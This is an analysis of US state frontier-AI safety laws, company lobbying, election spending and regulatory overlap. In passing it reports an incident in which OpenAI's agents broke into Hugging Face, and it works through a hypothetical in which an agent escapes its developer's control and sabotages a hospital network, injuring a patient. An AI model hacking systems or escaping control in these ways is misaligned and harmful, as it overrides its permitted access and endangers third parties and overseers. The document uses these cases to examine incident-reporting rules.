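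Older laws are still a poor substitute for a clear safety standard. They usually apply after something has gone wrong, and neither of the two that Bonta is using defines adequate containment for an AI agent. A judge may have to decide what counts as adequate after hearing from opposing experts, and developers won't know the standard until the case is over.

Bonta repeated his accusations in his newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). By early December, he appeared not to have sued any company under SB 53 itself. His office has said it is monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly.

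### Lawsuits from outside the state government

Private groups are also using the Unfair Competition Law. Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy organizations, including Public Citizen, asked the same court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They argue that none of the companies has a realistic plan to prevent further harm from its models.

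Their case shows that private groups can still sue even though SB 53 reserves its penalties for the attorney general. Unlike Attorney General Bonta, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property to sue under the Unfair Competition Law. By suing five developers at once, the groups avoid the objection that they are singling out OpenAI, but they will need evidence against each developer.

States without a frontier AI law can also sue. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, accusing them of releasing a product they knew could harm consumers. By November, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged harm to its users, including children.

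## What the frontier developers have supported and opposed

Anthropic and OpenAI both lobbied on the laws that now bind them, and their positions have changed since 2024. Anthropic cautiously supported SB 1047 and now wants stricter rules than any state has enacted. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, later asked California to defer to Europe or the federal government, and in May 2026 endorsed the Illinois bill, which requires audits.

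| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Cautious support after amendments | Opposed | Google and Meta opposed; xAI's founder, Elon Musk, gave cautious support; Microsoft not established |
| SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed on 8 September 2025 | Asked for companies under European or federal arrangements to count as compliant; supported the law later | On neither side of the legislature's list that September |
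| RAISE Act (2025) | Supported, by its own general account of recent state laws | Pressed for a text closer to California's, according to a critic | Not established |
| SB 315 (2026) | Asked for amendments; says it supported the new state laws | Endorsed in May 2026 | Not established |
| Federal preemption | Only under a strict federal law | Asked for it in March 2025; still wants a national standard | Not established |

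A company whose position is "not established" may still have taken a side, because companies often lobby in private or through trade associations. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the registered supporters of SB 53, and Anthropic was the only frontier developer among them. The committee listed no frontier developers as opponents, but it listed Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google. Chamber of Progress also opposed SB 315 in Illinois.

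CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have also agreed to let CAISI, the federal AI standards center, test their models before release. Those agreements are voluntary, so they are weak evidence of how the companies view binding state rules.

### Anthropic's move from disclosure to government control

In 2024 Anthropic wrote to Governor Newsom in tentative support of an amended SB 1047, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). The next year Anthropic published a transparency proposal, which it offered to state, federal and foreign legislators. CSIS compared the proposal with eight other sets of rules and commitments and found it was the only one without security measures, such as protection for model weights.

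SB 53 therefore required somewhat more than Anthropic had proposed, but Anthropic endorsed it. In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) said it still preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones but argued that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It wrote that the bill would formalize what it and many competitors already did. It also thought the bill should require more detail about tests and safeguards, give regulators a way to update the rules, and use a compute threshold less likely to miss powerful models.

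By June 2026 Anthropic had decided that disclosure was not enough. Its new proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, is much wider in scope than the state laws. It would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded developer with no products to sell, which the state laws miss. The lower compute threshold would probably cover most of the Claude models that Kaplan placed below 10^26 operations.

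The framework would also let a government agency act against a developer whose released models posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. The agency could seek fines, stop the company from releasing further models until it fixed the problem, and in extreme cases restrict models already on the market. Anthropic leaves open whether the agency could take these steps itself or would have to ask a court. Fines would rise with a company's global revenue. Contractors would have the whistleblower protection that California's legislators removed from SB 53.

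The framework is less ambitious on incident reporting. A developer would have to report the theft of its weights even if nobody was hurt, which fixes an odd gap in the state laws. But Anthropic kept California's 15-day deadline, although New York had already chosen 72 hours. It also kept the rule that a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following month. Under both Anthropic's definition and SB 53, that hack would have been reportable only as deception that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

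Anthropic holds that Congress should override state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the company's proposed framework, and only for the specific functions the federal law takes over. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the blocking power it proposes as going beyond any existing proposal in Congress, so for now the company's conditional support for preemption amounts to opposition.

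### OpenAI's case for leaving frontier rules to others

According to CSIS, OpenAI called in 2023 for governments to license powerful models. A year later it opposed a California bill that would have restricted their release. In *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a letter signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, OpenAI argued that biological, chemical and nuclear risks are matters of national security. It said that federal agencies had the expertise to manage these risks, and that states trying to build their own expertise would compete for the few specialists available. It also warned that strict rules could drive engineers and companies out of California. OpenAI did see a role for states on issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

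In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to shield AI developers from state laws that risked "bogging down innovation", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). When California continued to pursue regulation, OpenAI tried to have its existing commitments count toward compliance there.

On 11 August 2025, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked Newsom to have the state treat a developer as compliant if it had either signed the European Union's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*).

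OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the European code, and it had already committed to testing with CAISI. On a plain reading of the letter, OpenAI would have complied with California's law on the first day without doing anything new. The European code is fairly demanding, but the testing agreement that Lehane described covered only evaluations of a model's national security capabilities. A company that relied on that agreement alone might never have had to publish a framework or report an incident to Cal OES. SB 53 contains a far narrower version of the letter's idea: Cal OES can accept federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's.

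OpenAI eventually supported SB 53, but Gizmodo reports that it waited until the bill was fairly clearly going to pass. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, Nathan Calvin of Encode accused the company of working to weaken SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the last by pressing Governor Hochul to copy California. OpenAI subpoenaed Calvin over his work on SB 53, so he is not a neutral witness, but Lehane confirmed part of his account in the same article. Lehane said OpenAI had done particularly well in California and New York by working through the governors, who worried that they would lose a share of the AI economy if a law was too strict. Newsom's office replied that no single stakeholder had engineered his decisions.

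### The Illinois liability bill

OpenAI next backed Illinois's SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability after a catastrophe. In statements to Munis (2026) for *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, OpenAI confirmed its support for the bill's approach, while Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said "We are opposed to this bill" and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability."

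The bill would have protected a frontier developer from liability when its model caused death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have applied only if the developer had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A careless developer could still have been protected, even if its model had helped someone build a biological weapon.

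This means a developer could owe less for a larger disaster than for a smaller one. Suppose a company forgets to switch on a filter, and a criminal uses its model to poison people. If there are 99 victims, they can sue the company for negligence as usual, but if there are 100, they can recover from it only by proving recklessness.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Munis that the approach was "pretty indefensible", because companies would get almost complete protection in exchange for a weak requirement. Anat Lior of Drexel University pointed out that the law usually holds companies responsible for highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind. The bill also had no way to enforce the safety plan.

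OpenAI argued that SB 3444 would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. PPC Land reports that Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's Global Affairs team testified that inconsistent state rules "could create friction without meaningfully improving safety". Her argument supports matching rules across states, but not a liability shield, which neither California nor New York had. By offering a shield with conditions, the bill would have added another difference between the states.

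Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, which combined public safety plans and incident reports with liability for models that caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Neither company's first choice became law. Illinois enacted SB 315, which has no liability shield for catastrophes and leaves claims under other laws intact.

### "Reverse federalism"

OpenAI endorsed SB 315 in May 2026, less than two months after its support for SB 3444 became news. Lehane explained the new strategy to Politico shortly before the Illinois legislature's final vote. Under this strategy, several large states pass laws that mirror one another, and companies that sell the same models everywhere follow those laws across the country. Congress can later turn the shared text into a federal statute. Lehane calls this reverse federalism because a national government normally sets a standard and the states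 follow it.

On 2 June, OpenAI put the same idea into a blueprint for federal legislation that would codify recent and pending state laws, according to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Lehane (2026) gives the fullest account in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He says every state's rules should include a safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He argues that adding anything else risks "policy creep", and that states should leave highly technical reviews and national security decisions to federal experts.

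As in 2024, OpenAI thinks that Washington should test the most advanced models and that the goal is a national standard. But it used to see the states as an obstacle to that standard, and now sees them as the quickest way to get one. It has also accepted compulsory audits. Calvin admitted that he would have expected OpenAI to push Illinois to drop the audits and match the other two states. He thought the endorsement looked like "a deliberate reset".

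Lehane gave Politico a practical reason for the change. Legislation to block state laws had stalled in Congress, and he considered it obvious that large Democratic states would regulate AI in some form, so the only open question for OpenAI was what kind of regulation. He added that government involvement gives the public more confidence in the technology, at a time when opposition to AI was growing.

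Lehane said his strategy copied the technology industry's work on data privacy, where lobbyists won nearly identical laws in many states. Congress debated a federal privacy law but never passed one, which suggests that the final step of his strategy, a federal law, may never come either. Privacy advocates saw many of the state privacy laws as gifts to the industry because people couldn't sue over violations. If frontier AI law follows the same path, the state laws, including any gaps in them, will be the national standard for years.

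Matching laws are also harder to improve, because the first state to fix a gap breaks the match. OpenAI ran into this problem in August 2026, after the Hugging Face hack, when it asked California to make developers monitor models in training and evaluation for serious incidents, including conduct that could get past another organization's security controls. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called the request "a surprising 180". It addressed the kind of failure OpenAI had just had, but it also added to the shared template five weeks after Lehane had warned against additions.

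On 9 September, the company backed four more California bills, including the two auditing bills, SB 813 and AB 1405 (Nair, 2026). Newsom signed both that same day, so the endorsement can't have made much difference.

### Objections from industry and from safety groups

Trade associations made most of the public case against SB 53. In a joint letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. They objected to the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, because hackers might steal them from Cal OES, and to special whistleblower rules for one industry. They also considered a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

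The groups asked for a "right to cure", meaning at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could punish it. That would be reasonable for a missing web page but would work badly for a skipped safety test, because a test run two months after release can't protect anyone who used the model in the meantime.

Their main complaint was that the law applied to developers based on their size rather than the risk of their models. They cited DeepSeek to show that a small company can build a powerful model, and the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had made the same point. But in Illinois, opponents of SB 315 said the audit was too expensive for small firms. Legislators can't easily satisfy both objections, because covering the dangerous models that small developers build means imposing costs on those developers.

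Several venture capitalists oppose state rules altogether. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, are major donors to a political network that wants light regulation and one set of national rules instead of state laws.

Safety groups mostly supported the state laws while calling them weak. Encode and Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, and groups such as Redwood Research and The Midas Project registered in support. After the veto of SB 1047, a weak law may well have seemed better than none. The groups disagree more with OpenAI about what should come next. OpenAI's Lehane considers the shared text close to complete, while groups like Americans for Responsible Innovation reject SB 53 as a model for federal law.

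### Money in the 2026 elections

The dispute over regulation also became a contest between two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with around $100 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors.

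Its rival is Public First, whose super PACs support candidates who want stronger safeguards. The related nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said in its July announcement that neither donation could be used to influence any candidate's election.

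For two months, almost everyone assumed that Anthropic's gift to Public First could be used to influence elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic disclosed the restriction only in April, after a reporter asked whether the gift broke a ban on political contributions by government contractors. The ambiguity probably helped Public First by making its network look like a match for Leading the Future.

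The restricted money may still help the campaigns indirectly. A nonprofit of this type can't have election work as its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that such work must be less than half of its spending. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections and stay under that limit.

AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races by early November, Stan reports, citing a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The largest share went to one Democratic primary in Manhattan.

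### The race against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Other counts differ. Rogelberg reports that all the pro-safety groups together spent $19 million supporting him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in federal filings that the two networks spent a combined $21.3 million on the race. By Sledge's figures, that was 42 percent of their spending on primaries nationwide.

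Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 percent of the vote. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) points out that Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so his win was hardly a victory for opponents of regulation. Lasher had been the favorite and had $10 million of support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. On election night he told both AI companies that he wouldn't be taking his cues "from either of you".

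Calvin argued that the attacks had backfired, since Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. The attacks made him famous, but $15 million or more of advertising supporting him could also explain much of the rise, and nobody can tell from one result how much each contributed.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, thinks the networks were aiming at other politicians as much as at voters. In his view, Leading the Future wanted to show that anyone who regulates AI without the industry's input will become a target. If so, the warning had little effect on the frontier bills. The Illinois House passed SB 315 with no votes against it less than four weeks before the primary, when the campaign against Bores was well under way. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia won his race for the state Senate after defying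 White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill.

The general election went no better for the industry. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on it, mostly in safe seats, where a donor can back the winner without affecting the result. Its largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". According to Stan, Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

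State races may matter more than federal ones for laws like SB 53, and they cost much less. Politico reports that super PACs backed by Meta and Google spent $10.7 million on ten races for the California legislature, or about $1 million per race.

Headlines about a "proxy war" between Anthropic and OpenAI are only partly accurate. Anthropic's donations couldn't pay for campaign advertisements, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. The best-documented link to OpenAI is the donations from its president, Brockman. His role is still awkward for the company because he helped fund the campaign against the man who wrote the RAISE Act, which OpenAI presents as part of its emerging national standard.

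### Why the companies take these positions

The frontier laws give little support to critics' frequent suspicion that the companies want regulation in order to burden smaller rivals. SB 53 exempts small developers from most duties. OpenAI asked for such exemptions in its 2025 letter, and Anthropic praised them, while the trade associations opposing the bill wanted it to include small developers of risky models. A weaker version of the suspicion is more plausible, because the largest companies can bear fixed costs most easily. A $5 million audit would take only 0.01 percent of $50 billion in revenue. Lobbying to lower the revenue threshold would be good evidence for this motive. Anthropic's proposal would also cover companies with less revenue, but only if they spend over $1 billion a year on research.

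A company may also favor rules that it already follows, and Anthropic said it already did what SB 53 requires. Such a law costs the company little and stops rivals from gaining an advantage by disclosing less. A self-interested company and one worried about AI's risks would both support it, so Anthropic's support for SB 53 doesn't show which kind of company it is.

Anthropic's 2026 framework is better evidence of real concern. The company is asking for a compute threshold that would cover more of its models, fines that grow with its revenue, and an agency that could stop its releases, all of which go beyond current practice. However, proposing a law that Congress is unlikely to pass soon carries little risk, and Anthropic has meanwhile made its commitment to pause development more conditional. If a bill that let an agency block releases got close to a vote and threatened to delay a Claude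 model, and Anthropic still supported it without asking for new exceptions, that support would be hard to explain as anything but conviction.

Fear of stricter rules explains OpenAI's record up to early 2026 better than the alternatives do. The company opposed the strongest bill, asked for deference to arrangements it had already joined, supported SB 53 late, and backed a weak Illinois bill with a large benefit for developers. Lehane explains the change in similar but friendlier terms, saying he thought regulation was coming anyway and wanted to influence its content.

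That explanation fits the audits and the August request less well. OpenAI could have supported SB 315 while asking legislators to remove the audit, as industry groups had successfully done in California. It may have judged that the damage to its reputation from opposing audits would outweigh the burden of having them. Or the incidents of 2026 may have changed some minds inside the company, which wrote in a later article that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress". These explanations can all be partly true, since a company's lobbyists, researchers and president needn't agree.

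OpenAI's future choices would help show whether it sincerely supports audits or is mainly trying to avoid something worse. If it is sincere, it will probably support Michigan's bill, which also requires an audit, and oppose any federal law that would cancel the Illinois audit without replacing it. It will probably also back its August request when legislators turn it into a precise duty with penalties. If it is mainly trying to avoid something worse, it will probably praise these ideas in general but object to the drafts. As its August 2025 letter showed, OpenAI's specific requests to officials are better evidence of its motives than its general endorsements. California's lawsuit could also make more of the company's internal documents public.

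## How far the state laws conflict in practice

Opponents of state AI laws often complain that companies face a patchwork of rules. The complaint can mean three things. Two states might make rules that no company can obey at the same time, for example if one required developers to publish their tests of a model's knowledge of pathogens and another banned publishing them. One state might require more than another, so that a company that meets the stricter rule satisfies both. Or several states might require the same information, so that a company has to submit it several times.

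The California, New York and Illinois laws don't appear to contain rules that a company couldn't obey at the same time. Such rules would be the most serious kind of conflict, because a company could escape them only by leaving one of the states.

### What the differences amount to

Almost every duty in the three laws is a minimum, so a company can publish more, report sooner or keep records for longer. The laws also forbid a few things, such as lying about catastrophic risk or retaliating against safety staff, but no state requires anything that another forbids.

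| Difference among the three laws | Kind of conflict | What a company active in all three does |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents due in 15 days in California, 72 hours elsewhere | Stricter rule governs | Works to 72 hours |
| New York wants frameworks to explain "in detail" | Stricter rule governs | Writes one framework to New York's standard |
| Illinois wants machine-readable risk summaries | Stricter rule governs | Publishes that format for everyone |
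| Only Illinois requires an audit | Stricter rule governs | Hires one auditor a year |
| New York requires no anonymous channel for safety staff | Stricter rule governs | Runs one channel for all of them |
| New York and Illinois each want an ownership statement and a fee | Same rule twice | Files and pays twice |
| Each state wants summaries of risk from internal use | Same rule three times | Sends the summary to three agencies |
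| Each state wants its own incident report | Same rule three times | Sends the report to four offices |

Some smaller differences are easy to miss because the texts look almost identical. The final RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained" a frontier model, as California's law does. The Illinois General Assembly changed this to someone who "trains" one. Suppose a company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025 and has since trained only smaller, more efficient models that fall below the threshold. The California and New York laws would still cover it, but it could argue that the Illinois law no longer does. A court might well treat the two phrases as equivalent.

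Illinois also doesn't require a transparency report when a company shares a model with outsiders mainly for "researching" it. New York exempts sharing only if it is for development or evaluation. A company that previews a model for academics studying how people use it might therefore have to publish a report in New York but not in Illinois.

New York also exempts accredited colleges doing academic research, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). A large university can have more than $500 million in revenue, so one that trained a frontier model would have the full set of duties in the other two states, though few universities could afford to train one.

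In all of these cases, a cautious company can simply follow the broader rule.

### One incident under four sets of rules

Suppose a large frontier developer releases a model on 6 March 2028, when every part of the three laws is in force. By then it needs a published safety framework and a transparency report with machine-readable summaries. One copy of each on its website is enough for all three states. It also needs current ownership statements in New York and Illinois, which it has to file separately.

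At 9 a.m. on Monday 27 March, the company discovers that an agent running on the model escaped its control, broke into a hospital network in Munich and shut down equipment, injuring a patient. This is a critical safety incident in all three states, because the company lost control of a frontier model and someone was hurt. The definitions don't require the injury to happen in the state, or even in the United States.

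The European deadlines come from CSIS's summary of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, so the example assumes that the company has signed it. It also assumes that all the deadlines run from Monday morning.

| Latest time to report | Recipient | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 28 March, 9 a.m. | Police or another suitable authority | 24-hour rule in all three states, if lives are still in danger |
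| Wednesday 29 March | European authorities | Two days, if the attack seriously disrupted critical infrastructure |
| Thursday 30 March, 9 a.m. | New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Thursday 30 March, 9 a.m. | Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours |
| Saturday 1 April | European authorities | Five days, for a serious cybersecurity breach |
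| Tuesday 11 April | Cal OES | 15 days |
| Tuesday 11 April | European authorities | 15 days, for harm to a person's health |

If nobody is still in danger, the first deadline depends on whether shutting down the hospital's equipment counts as a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If it does, the European report is due first, on Wednesday; otherwise, the New York and Illinois deadline on Thursday comes first. California's deadline makes no practical difference, because the company will have written its report twelve days before it.

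The state reports add little work, because all three states require the same few facts. The company could write one page on Wednesday night and send it to all four state offices. Finding out what the agent did takes the most work, but the company has to do it only once. The company needs a separate legal analysis for Europe, because the European categories are different.

If patients are still in danger, a single call could satisfy the 24-hour rule in all three states. The rule doesn't name a state agency, so the company can alert any authority suited to the incident, here presumably the German police. It should still send the ordinary reports, even though California and New York make their longer deadlines "subject to" the 24-hour rule. A company might read that phrase to mean that the 24-hour alert replaces the ordinary report, but then the state agencies would not be told about the most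 urgent incidents.

If the company later reassesses the risk from its own internal use of the model, it has to duplicate some work by sending a summary to three agencies. If it changes its framework, it only has to publish the new version once, within 30 days. The Illinois auditor may then check whether the company kept its promises about responding to incidents.

The company would gain little by making California wait, since Cal OES might hear about the hospital from New York's office first. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would help officials notice if a company gave two states different accounts. It wouldn't reduce the number of reports the company has to file unless the other states agreed to accept the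 shared copy.

### How the states kept their laws compatible

The laws fit together mainly because legislators copied from one another. CSIS found that important state lawmakers coordinated their work and that many of the same companies and advocacy groups took part in each debate. After California enacted SB 53, bills in other states quickly moved toward its wording, which CSIS calls a possible "lock-in effect".

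Connecticut has also copied part of the template. Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the state's SB 5 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers and uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. The ban on retaliation took effect on 1 October 2026, and companies need an anonymous reporting channel by 1 January 2027. A developer that already has a channel for California should have little to add.

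California and Illinois also bar their cities and counties from adding frontier AI rules. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's law does not address local rules, so New York City could perhaps try to pass its own.

Companies can also use one document for several laws. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* (2026), drawing on an analysis by the law firm Cooley, reports that a developer can largely reuse its California framework in New York. The developer may have to add detail for New York, but California allows frameworks more detailed than its law requires.

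### Clauses that accept a federal standard

All three laws also provide for a future federal rule by letting a developer follow an approved federal standard in place of certain state requirements. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) calls these interoperability provisions.

According to Counsel Stack's copy of the California code, Cal OES would first adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal document must be intended to address catastrophic risk, and its incident-reporting standards must be at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that then declares it will follow the federal standard satisfies California's incident rules by meeting the federal ones, even if it reports only to the federal government. If it breaks the federal standard, it also violates California law.

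The clause could become useful without an act of Congress because guidance documents count. For example, CAISI, the federal AI standards center, might publish voluntary guidance asking developers to report incidents within 72 hours. If California accepted it, state law would require a company that opted in to follow guidance that was optional under federal law.

New York's clause works in much the same way. Illinois's clause is harder to satisfy, because the federal standard must also require independent audits, but it covers more of the state's rules. In California and New York, following the federal standard replaces only the state's incident-reporting rules. In Illinois, it counts as compliance with "this Act", which Morrison Foerster read as covering frameworks, audits and incident reports. The wording might even extend to the whistleblower rules and the state's fee, but a company counts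 as compliant only "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard, so Illinois could dispute that broader reading.

In the hospital example, the CAISI guidance could replace the reports to California and New York with one federal report. If the guidance didn't require audits, the company would still have to report to the two Illinois offices. If it also allowed 15 days for reporting, New York would probably reject it too, because 15 days is five times the state's own deadline. The company would then file as many reports as before, with one to CAISI replacing the one to Cal OES.

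State officials would have to make these judgments, and Morrison Foerster points out that the clauses give officials broad discretion. Nobody appears to have used the clauses yet.

The provisions that let developers meet a state's reporting requirements through other standards apply only to federal standards. A developer can't satisfy California by sending it proof of a report to New York, even though the New York report contains the same facts and is due sooner. Legislators could fix this by having their states accept reports filed with one another, which would reduce three state filings to one without federal action.

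### Is there already a national standard?

When Pritzker signed SB 315, Capitol News Illinois reported that the signature created a de facto national standard. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls the three laws nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement. Dunne argues on economic grounds that many developers will probably follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as global companies did with Europe's data protection law, because running a separate system for each market is more trouble. KPMG more cautiously presents the national standard as a question.

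Levi and colleagues at the law firm Skadden disagree, writing that Illinois has added to "an emerging patchwork of state-specific AI laws". However, two of the differences they list no longer exist. New York's $100 million compute-cost test and 100-person casualty threshold were in the text that the legislature replaced in March 2026.

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is a better example of a real difference. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, calls the deadline and some of the law's other provisions "a marked departure" from California's law. A company covered by both laws, though, has to report sooner but does not need to run two reporting systems.

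The mistakes about New York are still some evidence for the critics. KPMG's comparison, updated in August 2026, describes the New York amendment as awaiting votes, although Governor Hochul had signed it five months earlier. If professional advisers have trouble keeping track of three short laws, companies will have to pay someone to check them carefully.

The claim of a national standard is strongest for what companies publish. Someone in Texas can read the same safety framework as someone in Illinois, and will be able to read the same audit summary. The claim is much weaker for enforcement, because Texas officials don't receive the incident reports and the state's attorney general can't sue under any of the three laws when a company breaks its framework. If Illinois repealed its audit requirement, no other state would require an audit.

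A more serious objection than confusion is that when the strictest rule governs in practice, any large state can tighten the rules for the whole country, but no state can loosen them. A voter in Ohio has no say in whether Illinois requires an audit, though the audit may affect the price or release date of a model sold in Ohio. Supporters can reply that Congress represents those voters and can replace the state rules whenever it agrees on federal ones. The Constitution also puts some limits on how far one state can regulate business in others.

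### What the differences cost

Critics of the patchwork mostly describe its cost without giving figures. Londono's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, draws on experience with other digital technologies to call regulatory patchworks "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The Washington Examiner opinion article *The high price of regulating AI* calls fragmentation "a tax on experimentation". There seems to be no good public estimate of what it costs one developer to comply with all three frontier laws.

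Any estimate of the cost of having separate state laws would have to count only what a company would save if one equally strict law replaced all three. Illinois's audit is expensive, but a single federal law with the same audit would be just as expensive, so the audit itself would not count.

A rough calculation suggests that duplicate filings cost a developer little. A company covered by all three laws sends each state four internal-use summaries a year, so eight of the twelve are duplicates. It also files one extra ownership statement and, if it has one critical safety incident, two extra incident reports. That makes eleven duplicate filings. If each took a lawyer 20 hours at $1,000 an hour, which seems a high estimate for adapting an existing document, the total would be $220,000. That is about 0.04 percent of a developer's revenue if it takes in $500 million.

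New York and Illinois also charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running the states' regulatory systems, while California charges nothing. If the two states each spent $6 million a year and divided it equally among a dozen companies, each company would pay $500,000 per state. One federal office might do the work for less than two state offices.

The largest cost might come from lawsuits. If a company breaks its framework once, three state attorneys general can each investigate, demand documents and sue over the same conduct. The legal bills could easily exceed the fines. A company can't avoid them by following the strictest rule, because in this case it has already broken that rule.

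Patrick McLaughlin, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, worries about a "50-state tollbooth problem", according to the institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026). He compares AI developers to ships paying tolls on the Rhine in medieval Germany. The comparison fits the fees and ownership statements well, since a company has to pay or file again in each state. It doesn't fit the safety framework, which a company can write once and use everywhere.

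Three state laws currently cover frontier safety, plus Connecticut's whistleblower rules, and the thresholds exempt startups from most or all of the duties. The Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank that wants a federal framework to replace state laws, warns that an AI company could theoretically face 51 different laws on the same activity, and that startups would suffer most.

The much larger counts of state AI laws include laws on other subjects. Dunne counts over 1,200 AI-related bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. Only two of those were general frontier laws. R Street's *AI Policy Contagion* counts more than 1,500 bills with some connection to AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* examines 276 enacted bills, including state budgets that fund AI research and bans on using AI to make child sexual abuse material. The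 three frontier laws would make up about 1 percent of a list that size.

These counts may show that AI companies face a confusing number of state laws on chatbots, hiring and other uses. That could be a good reason for Congress to act, but it is weak evidence against the frontier laws, which are few and very similar.

Some supporters of free markets accept the basic approach of the three laws. In *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, October 2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. He is arguing about what the law should require, not which government should enact it, so a person could agree with him and still want Congress to write the rule.

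### Will the laws drift apart?

The three laws match closely now, but each state can change its own. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 operations and the others didn't, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would need a transparency report only in California. The company would probably publish the report on its website, so people everywhere could read it.

New York could move faster by regulation. For example, its new office might set a format for frameworks that doesn't fit a company's existing document. Ziosi and others argue in their Carnegie report that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere, so regulators in one state may make decisions that other states then have to respond to.

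New states are harder to predict, and some may depart from the template, as Michigan's bill does. Even if a dozen more states copied SB 53, each could require its own filings. At $20,000 per filing, submitting four summaries and an ownership statement to each of the twelve would cost a total of $1.2 million a year. That is still a small amount for a large developer, but the case for one shared reporting system would by then be very strong.

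Officials in different states can also interpret the same wording differently. Cal OES decided that OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face hack, but New York's office could treat a similar hack as deception that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. A company that relied on California's interpretation would then break New York's law. It can avoid this by reporting an incident to every state if any of them might require it. Disagreements about an ambiguous framework are harder to manage, because one attorney general might accept the company's interpretation while another sues after a release, when the company can no longer follow the stricter one.

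R Street has nearly the opposite worry, that bad ideas spread from state to state. One example, though not R Street's, is the odd rule in all three states' frontier laws that a developer must report stolen model weights only if someone dies or is injured. Uniform laws are cheaper to follow, but they also repeat one legislature's mistakes.

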